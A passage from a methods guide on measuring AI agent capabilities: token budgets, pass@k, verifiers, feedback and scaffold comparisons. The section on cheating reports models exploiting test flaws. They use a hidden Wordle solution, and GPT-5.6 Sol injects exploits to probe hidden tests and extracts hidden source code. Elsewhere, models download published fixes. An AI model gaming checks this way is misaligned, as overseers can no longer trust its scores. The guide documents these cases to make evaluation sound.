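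The units probably differ too, with the post reporting relative increases rather than percentage points. It also gives a gain of about 22 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, but the average gain from 64,000 tokens was 11.9 points. A cumulative curve can't fall, so the gain from 1 million tokens can't exceed the gain from 64,000. If both figures describe the same runs, the 22 per cent must be a relative increase. The models finished with success rates of about 66 per cent on the two software benchmarks, where a relative increase of 25 per cent would be roughly 13 points.

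A statement such as "more tokens raised the score by 25 per cent" needs to include both token budgets and both scores. The baseline budget is often unavailable. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had to estimate the typical budget from the number of tokens their own runs had used by the point where the published time or step limit would have stopped them.

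A full curve is not always worth reporting. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests in a note on metrics that a raw score is fine if the budget is reasonable and extra spending would barely change the score. Under this protocol, a single score would be enough for HealthBench but not for FrontierMath.

### New tasks or more reliable successes

A success rate that rises with more tokens could mean that the model is solving new tasks or that it is solving the old ones more often. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that a successful run on them uses.

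They used these measures to compare older models with newer ones. Reach grew on all six benchmarks. On FrontierMath, they estimate from a fitted model that the newest system is 63 percentage points more likely than the oldest to bring a task of average difficulty within reach, although the estimate rests on 12 tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was under 4 points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, but efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI says that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

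These comparisons explain why newer models score higher, not what extra tokens do for one model, but an evaluator can apply the same measures to one model at two token budgets. In the invented sweep, 8 of the 26 added passes are on the 10 tasks the model could already do, where its success rate rises from 80 to 96 per cent. The other 18 are on five newly solved tasks. Suppose the model passed these five in 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1 of their runs. By the two-run rule, the model can now do four of them, and the fifth needs more runs before anyone relies on the result.

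The original claim that the model "could solve more with a larger budget" is true, even if "more" means more tasks. The results are evidence against the more precise claim that the model would pass at least half its runs on at least 6 of the 30 unsolved tasks with 20 million tokens. In the sweep, it solved only five of those tasks at all, even with 50 million tokens. A sixth task might have been missed, but a task with a true success rate of one half fails five independent runs in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

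### Late successes and their cost

In their March study, AISI and Irregular looked for successes that would not appear under ordinary limits. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks, AISI with 50 million tokens per run and Irregular with 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models improved with larger budgets, and the newer ones improved more. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved with between 10 and 50 million.

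That is good evidence that a limit of 10 million tokens was too low to show everything the models could do. It is weaker evidence that those tasks need such long runs, because additional runs at that limit might have solved some of them. AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that it can't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run for its easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the hard ones, though a few approached $100. The total cost grows quickly because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

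Irregular proposes cost per success as a guide to whether an attack is economically feasible. It is the cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. If *X*(*b*) is the total cost of *N* runs that stop at budget *b*, then

$$\text{cost per success}(b) = \frac{X(b)}{N\,S(b)}.$$

The number of tokens used per success is very high when the budget is very small, because few runs or none succeed. It falls as more runs have time to finish. Eventually it rises again, because most of the remaining runs have made a fatal error or face a problem they can't solve, and extending them uses more tokens without producing successes. AISI saw this pattern on its difficult challenges and recommends looking for the lowest point when choosing a budget.

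The 30 harder tasks in the invented evaluation follow the same pattern. Many runs end well before the limit because the model submits a wrong repair. The example measures usage in tokens so that it doesn't depend on a price.

| Limit per run | Tokens used by all 150 runs | Passes | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250 million | 0 | No passes |
| 10 million | 900 million | 8 | 113 million |
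| 25 million | 1,750 million | 14 | 125 million |
| 50 million | 2,850 million | 18 | 158 million |

Of these limits, 10 million tokens uses the fewest tokens per pass, and a company that only wants repairs might choose it. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should set a higher limit, since 10 of the 18 passes came after that point, and 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were also solved only after 10 million tokens. The average understates how many tokens each extra pass took in the last doubling. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens used another 1,100 million tokens for four passes, or 275 million each.

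### Longer tasks need more tokens

A sweep also needs a sensible upper limit, and the time a skilled person would take offers a rough guide. For its July post, AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The number of tokens followed a power law in human working time *H*:

$$\text{tokens} \approx aH^{p}, \qquad p \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

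With these exponents, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, found a steeper increase, with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens for tasks that take people ten times as long.

AISI adds a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's own exponents. With an exponent of 1, going from a minute to an hour would multiply the tokens by 60, but going from thousands to millions suggests a factor closer to a thousand. The rule gives a starting point for a sweep but should not replace one.

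A more basic limitation is that the relation includes only tasks that some agent solved. A task that no agent solved has no token count, so the data can't show whether it would need a billion tokens or is beyond current models. The missing tasks may also distort the slope. Long tasks that take an agent unusually few tokens are the most likely to be solved before a run reaches its limit, so the relation may understate what a typical long task requires. The relation estimates how many tokens a success would take if the model can succeed, but it isn't evidence that the model can.

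Newer models can also depart from this pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that each of the six would take an expert at least eight hours.

If longer tasks usually need more tokens, a low token limit will cut them off first and shorten a model's estimated time horizon. AISI normally measures cybersecurity horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a required success rate of 80 per cent rather than 50. In its July post, it estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

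The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, so a doubling time of four months measured with the smaller budget would be two and a half months with the larger one.

The July estimate supports the claim that these models can do considerably longer tasks with more tokens, but the 14-hour figure is much less certain and should carry a wide margin of error. In May the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks. AISI also wrote in May that without the low token limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons at all. It had deliberately chosen the low limit, which understated the models' abilities but kept the models comparable over time. The July estimate uses a statistical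 fit designed for runs that stop at a limit.

### Runs that lose a correct answer

The success curve cannot fall, because a run counts as a success once it has produced a correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This is reasonable when someone can recognise the correct answer as it appears, as an attacker can when a break-in works. But a patient who asks a medical question sees only the model's final answer.

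McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this matters in runs where the model received no feedback. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which they attribute to models keeping correct answers once they had found them. That would explain why counting only the last submission didn't lower the success rate, but not why counting only the first didn't, since they also report that success on SWE-Bench Pro rose 12.7 points after the first submission in these runs.

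In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where longer reasoning does harm, using tasks meant to mislead models. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the prompt asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent, or to about 80 per cent when irrelevant computer code replaced the statements about probability. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on the version with code.

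In a second set-up, Gema and colleagues left the length of reasoning to the models, sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently when the length was left to the models than when the prompt requested it, as one would expect if confusion explains part of the effect.

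Models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the loss of accuracy in predicting students' grades. These experiments used at most about 16,000 reasoning tokens before a single answer. An agent that spends 10 million tokens can run its code and find its mistakes, so the results do not transfer directly to long programming runs.

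Newer studies find the same kind of harm in other settings. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how often models changed their answers as budgets grew, and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of small open models after each step and made them answer immediately. One model, VL-Rethinker, scored 73.0 per cent on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, when it reasoned to the end. It would have scored 84.9 per cent if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

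The gap of 11.9 points is the share of questions on which the model reached the right answer but did not finish with it. Nobody could recover those points in practice, because knowing when to stop requires knowing the answer. Some early correct answers may be lucky guesses, but Caldarella and colleagues found the loss more often on open questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), where guessing is easier.

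A success curve that credits the first correct answer has the same gap. When a run allows several answers, the evaluator can also plot the share of runs whose latest answer is correct. This second curve can fall, and its distance below the first shows how much success a user would lose without a way to recognise the right answer. The two curves are identical in the invented sweep because each run ends when the model submits its repair.

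### How fragile a plateau is

Plateaus, where more tokens add little or nothing to performance, seem to be common. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in models from every release period, and that this number grew over time. Finding a plateau in a single test is harder, because the slope at the end of the curve depends on the few successes that occur in the last half of the token budget.

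The problem is worst on FrontierMath. With 12 tasks and 5 runs each, a model has 60 runs per condition, so each success adds 1.67 percentage points. If one run succeeds in the second half of the budget, the end slope is 1.67 / 0.301, or about 5.5 points per tenfold increase. The threshold for weak growth is 1, but the slope cannot take any value between 0 and 5.5. A single late success can therefore change the conclusion from "this model has reached a plateau" to "this model is still improving." Pooling both conditions gives 120 runs, but one late success still produces a slope of 2.8.

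More tokens might still help even if no runs succeed late in the budget. If 60 independent runs produce no late successes, the true share of runs that would succeed in that part of the budget could still be almost 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to a slope of about 16. Runs on the same task are not independent, so the uncertainty is even greater.

Even on a larger benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks and 5 runs each, two late successes in 500 runs are enough to exceed the threshold. The results there look much like chance. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the threshold only without feedback, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so only with feedback.

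A curve can also flatten because runs have ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when another model judged that it kept submitting the same answer. Without feedback, 94 per cent of the FrontierMath runs ended this way and 6 per cent used all their tokens. Most runs had therefore stopped before the right-hand end of that curve, so its flatness is weak evidence of what they would have done with more tokens and a reason to try something new. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving at the limit, 34 per cent of the runs without feedback used all their tokens.

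When a model's performance really does stop improving with more tokens, evaluators should still report the score at which it levelled off. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, both the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

The slope of 6.6 in the invented sweep comes from four late passes. If they were independent, random variation alone would allow a true slope anywhere from about 2 to 17, so it is fair to say the curve is still rising, but the 6.6 is imprecise. If all four were on the same task, leaving out that task would reduce the end slope to zero. Measuring over a wider interval gives a steadier estimate but can hide flattening near the end. From 10 to 50 million tokens, there are 12 added passes and the slope is 8.6.

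More runs are the better remedy, but not every task needs the same number. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps adding runs where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. The hypothetical evaluator could add no runs to the 10 tasks that the model already solves 96 per cent of the time, and spend the money on the task that it passed once in five runs and on any others where runs were still going at 50 million tokens.

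## Handling repeated attempts, feedback and cheating

A budget sweep uses the extra tokens to extend a single run. An evaluator can also use them for more runs. A total of 20 million tokens can be used for one run of 20 million (serial scaling) or for ten runs of 2 million, each starting afresh (parallel scaling).

A fresh start helps when the model made a bad choice early in a run and would have stuck with it, but not when the task needs more tokens than a short run allows. In the invented evaluation, all ten attempts at each of the 30 harder tasks failed within 2 million tokens. By 10 million tokens, half the total budget of ten short runs, 8 of the 150 longer runs had passed.

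### The chance of at least one success

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a success rate of 1 per cent and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from a sample of runs. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator runs the task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*:

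$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *n*, and the numerator is the number of choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the sample all failed. For a benchmark, the evaluator averages the result over the tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in one of five runs at a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@2. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no success, so the estimate is 40 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 20 per cent into the first formula gives 36 per cent. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, with estimates that are too low on average.

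The estimator doesn't correct for having too few runs. When *k* equals *n*, it gives 100 per cent if any run passed and zero otherwise. The invented model passed one of the new tasks once in five runs, so its estimated pass@5 on that task is 100 per cent, but five runs are too few to support that estimate. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per task to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

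Applying the first formula to a benchmark's average score is also a mistake. A model that always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others has an average success rate of 1 per cent, and its pass@100 is still 1 per cent. In a real example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 per cent of them. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

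### Someone has to pick the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of *k* answers. One of their models solved 37.7 per cent of 164 short programming problems with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent when the tests were used to choose among 100 attempts. Most of that gain disappeared when, instead of using the tests, they submitted the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, which solved 44.5 per cent.

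Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the best-known case for repeated attempts. They gave a model 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. It solved 56 per cent of the problems at least once, up from 15.9 per cent with a single attempt. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

Brown and colleagues' results on MATH were less useful in practice, because the right answers were hard to pick out without the answer key. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they selected answers by majority vote or with models trained to score answers, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. More attempts also don't always produce a right answer. The Pythia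 family of models solved no problems on a competitive programming benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Tests can help with the selection problem in software by checking each answer, but they can accept wrong ones. The same is true of other verifiers, the general term for anything that checks answers, including proof checkers and language models. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 100 right answers and about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts is right only about half the time.

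More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer any more likely to be right. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, and *s* the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),$$

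which can never exceed *a*/*s*. In the example, *a* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.0199.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | The first accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The ceiling is lower for harder tasks. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 92 per cent for a model that is right 10 per cent of the time and 9 per cent for one that is right 0.1 per cent of the time. Extension claims are usually about tasks the model has rarely or never solved, and on those tasks even a good verifier accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

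Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on two sets of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor original tests, so it should be smaller where the tests are thorough.

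Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed these errors if they had used the same tests to choose programs and to grade them. The 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite has this weakness, because it counts repairs that passed the project's tests and doesn't measure how many were wrong.

Adding more verifiers may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgements lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. The safest course is to have people check a small sample of accepted answers to estimate the error rate before paying for thousands of attempts.

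### Telling the model whether it is right

An evaluator can also give a model oracle feedback, which tells it during a run whether its submitted answer is correct according to the answer key. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run, with and without this feedback, and measured how much the later submissions raised the success rate above that of the first. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made a difference of 4 points or less, and its effect on success was not statistically significant.

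Feedback may help partly by keeping the model working. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98 per cent of runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. With feedback, 46 per cent ended that way and half reached a correct answer. Successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, so the models were not simply finding the same answers faster.

The runs without feedback also depend on the answer key, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct. Even the 9.3 points are therefore available only to a user who can recognise the right answer among several. Under this scoring, a model could pass a four-option multiple-choice question by submitting every option, so McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

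Oracle feedback is realistic when the user would have a similar way to check answers. McFadyen and colleagues give code execution, formal proofs and the outputs of tools as examples. A mathematician with a proof checker gets the same yes or no that the model got in the test. They consider feedback less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. A patient who asks for a diagnosis, for example, has no similar way to check whether it is correct.

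In programming, test results may or may not be feedback that a model would have in real use. A company with a new fault has only its older tests, which the faulty program may already pass. Letting the model run the project's existing tests gives it feedback the company would also have. Reporting the results of the grading tests gives it information the company lacks, because whoever wrote those tests in the invented evaluation knew the correct repair.

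### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same total budget. The table gives average success rates at the study's token limits and the total budget above which the ten shorter runs did better than the long one.

| Benchmark | One run | At least one of ten runs | Budget above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
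| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million tokens |

Short runs are enough for answering questions, but on the programming and mathematics tasks each run needs many tokens to make progress. The gain on FrontierMath is too small to mean much. Six models attempted 12 tasks each, and the unrounded gain of 2.8 points amounts to two of the 72 pairs of model and task.

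Grading errors may have inflated the large gain on HealthBench. A language model grades the answers on a continuous scale, and the study's pass-or-fail analyses use a cut-off of 0.38. When McFadyen and colleagues compared this judge with two stronger ones, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 and were about as often too high as too low. Such errors cancel out in an average, but pass@10 depends on the highest of ten scores, which is likely to contain an upward error. The researchers' argument that the errors cancel out therefore does not hold for pass@10.

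If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.30 would score above the cut-off more than a third of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would almost always pass. But the errors cluster on particular questions, so the effect is smaller, though some of the rise from 50 to 78 per cent may still be noise. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable. Its judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, wrongly accepted answers would add about half a point over ten submissions and five points over a hundred, compared with a measured gain of 19 points.

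Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. The trend is rough because it is based on only six models, and part of it may arise because newer models solve more tasks in a single run and so have less room to improve. That can't explain why GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on short runs may underestimate the newest models on tasks like these.

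### More attempts, more chances to cheat

Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of passing this way, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts does so is 63 per cent. Honest solutions found at the same rate would produce the same pass@k score.

The risk can grow faster when the model remembers earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models used the exploit. They often needed several games to discover it, and after using it once they almost always used it again. A test that stopped after the first game would have missed much of this behaviour.

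How often cheating affects a score depends on the benchmark's defences. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found an action that looked like an exploit in 13.8 per cent of 1,300 runs. In 10.2 per cent of runs, the model submitted a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of the 132 attempts reviewers identified earned any credit, though this count excludes any they missed.

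*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3 per cent. Eight of them earned points, which the benchmark's developers set to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points. The two benchmarks define an attempt differently, so the gap between 13.8 and 1.3 per cent doesn't show that one set of tasks leads to more exploit attempts.

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. On one task it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

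METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating runs as failures is METR's standard method. It may underestimate the model, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out makes it look better than it is. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter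 most to the estimate.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

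The 270-hour figure is therefore poor evidence that Sol could do tasks of that length, and 11.3 hours is not an upper limit. To find out what the model could do without cheating, an evaluator would have to remove the exploits and rerun the tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

### Rules to fix before the runs

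An evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find a reasonable-sounding rule that favours the preferred conclusion. The rules for counting a success should therefore be in writing before the first run. They should cover at least these points:

1. **What has to pass.** If a task counts as solved when any of *k* runs passes, report *k* and the total tokens for all *k* runs.
2. **Which submission counts.** Count any correct submission only if the actor in the claim could recognise it as correct. Otherwise count the last one.
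3. **What feedback the model gets.** Give it only the checks that the actor named in the claim would have.
4. **Who chooses and who grades.** If tests select the answer to submit, use different and stricter tests to grade it.
5. **What counts as cheating.** Say who will look for it and how to score it. Treating it as a failure is a sensible default, with the result under other treatments alongside.
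6. **When to repeat a run.** McFadyen and colleagues reran every run in which a single call to the model exceeded 90 minutes. The reason for a rerun should be a fault of this kind and never the fact that the model failed.
7. **How many runs each task gets.** An evaluator who keeps adding runs until one passes, and then reports pass@5, has not measured pass@5.

If people can't review every run, they should start with passes on tasks that the model rarely solves, because those passes are the most likely to result from cheating or a verifier error. In the invented sweep, they would start with the task that the model passed in one of five runs. If the model passed it by editing the tests, the pass becomes a failure and the number of newly solved tasks falls from five to four.

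## Testing whether tools and scaffolding help

A fair test of a scaffold needs more controls than a token-budget sweep, which varies only one number. Replacing one scaffold with another usually changes several parts at once, along with the number of tokens the model uses.

### What to hold fixed

To test whether a scaffold helps, the evaluator changes only the scaffold and keeps the same model, tasks and budget. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, also fixes the context window, the deadline for each run and the software that serves the model. It treats prompts, retry rules and output limits as parts of the scaffold.

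Internet access can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Otherwise, a scaffold with a better web tool might have scored higher just because it made the answers easier to find.

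Tests of new tools or scaffolding also need fresh runs of the old setup, as budget sweeps do. On 45 hard programming tasks, Liu and Han found that swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median 13 per cent of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13 per cent, while swapping the model changed 26 per cent. They calculate that one run of each scaffold on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the same test would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

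Many scaffold comparisons are small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and for one model the best scaffold passed four more tasks than the worst. But another model passed 11 tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun.

### Changing one part at a time

A buyer can swap whole scaffolds to choose a product, but this doesn't show why the product works. To find out why, the evaluator changes one part of the scaffold at a time, starting from a failure seen in the transcripts.

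| Part | Failure it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Tools | The model cannot see or change something the task depends on |
| Context management | The history overflows the context window, or the model loses a detail it needs |
| Planning | The model loses track of the steps or stops too early |
| Several agents | Nobody checks the work, so an early mistake survives to the end |
| Answer selection | The model finds a right answer but submits a wrong one |

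The list overlaps with an older one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which sorted such improvements into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and generating data.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold whose planning, tools and context management they could change separately. They tested four models on two software benchmarks, in 176 settings. Context management helped most when the context window was small, mainly by preventing overflow. Planning raised the success rate of weaker models, which otherwise often stopped before editing anything. For stronger models, it mostly saved money by reducing repeated checks. Ready-made file tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while the other models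 did about as well with a command line alone and cost less to run.

Removing the file tools also removed the automatic checks that ran after each edit, so the result measures the combined effect of the tools and the checks.

Fixing one cause of failure doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed, either. mini-SWE-agent has no context management, and in one of Liu and Han's tests, 11 of its 45 runs failed because the context window overflowed. The other two scaffolds each lost at most one run this way. But most of the 11 runs were on tasks that the model also failed with the other scaffolds, so preventing the overflow would have gained far fewer than 11 passes.

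### Development tasks and held-out tasks

Improving a scaffold takes many rounds of reading failed runs, changing something and trying again. The evaluator should do this on development tasks, then report the result on held-out tasks that were not used to guide the changes.

Luck alone inflates a score on the tasks used for tuning. The invented model scores 20 per cent because it passes 10 tasks 80 per cent of the time and never passes the other 30. Suppose the evaluator tries ten new prompts that have no effect. If the runs are independent, each prompt's score varies with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the best of the ten will score about 22 per cent on average. An evaluator who reports only that prompt will report a false gain of about 2 points. Running the chosen prompt again would remove this error, even on the same tasks, if only the new runs were counted.

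A second set of runs would not remove changes that work only because of a quirk in the tasks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied automated tuning, in which one model proposes changes to a scaffold and the search keeps the version that scores best. Of the 25 combinations of tuning method, model and benchmark they looked at, 21 showed a significant gain on the tuning tasks. They then disabled any shortcuts they found in the new scaffold and measured how far the score fell. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54 per cent of the gain. They consider this a minimum, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

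One benchmark in the study, LiveMath, has multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This "stronger result" option was the right answer all 21 times. All three tuning methods found this pattern and built it into the scaffold.

Held-out tasks reveal some of these shortcuts. Excluding ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks in 13 of 15 combinations and less than half as large in 8. In four of those 8, the tuned scaffold did worse than the original. But the odd option in LiveMath also appeared in the held-out questions. With a tuned scaffold, one small model correctly answered all 53 questions that contained it but only 22 of the other 71. Held-out tasks from the same source can share the same flaw, so the evaluator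 should also read the scaffold and, if possible, include tasks from another source.

Tuning a scaffold for single attempts can also reduce what a model can do with many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a tuned scaffold for the open model GPT-OSS-20B on three new kinds of classification task. The tuned scaffold scored slightly higher than the untuned one at pass@1 on two of them, but 6 to 11 points lower at pass@64 on all three. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do with many attempts should therefore compare scaffolds at more than one value of *k*.

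The hypothetical evaluator discovered the problem with the file viewer while reading transcripts from the original 40 tasks. The evaluator can still use those tasks to test a claim about those 40 alone, but needs new tasks to test a claim about programming tasks in general.

### Comparing at equal cost

A scaffold that makes three copies of the model vote uses about three times as many tokens. If it scores higher, the old scaffold might have done just as well with three times the tokens. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving the original scaffold as much computation as the tuned one, for example by running it several times and combining the answers. On CREATE, a test of creative associations, the extra computation alone reproduced 49 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain. With an open Qwen model, the original scaffold with extra computation did better than the tuned one.

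Two scaffolds that use the same number of tokens may not cost the same. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Over 100 steps, Claude Code would use 1.66 million of the invented evaluation's 2 million tokens on these alone. But providers charge less for input they have recently processed. In Liu and Han's study, one charged 29 per cent of the normal price for such tokens and another charged 3 per cent. A strict token limit could therefore end a Claude Code run early even though the run was cheap, so scaffolds are worth comparing at equal tokens and again at equal cost.

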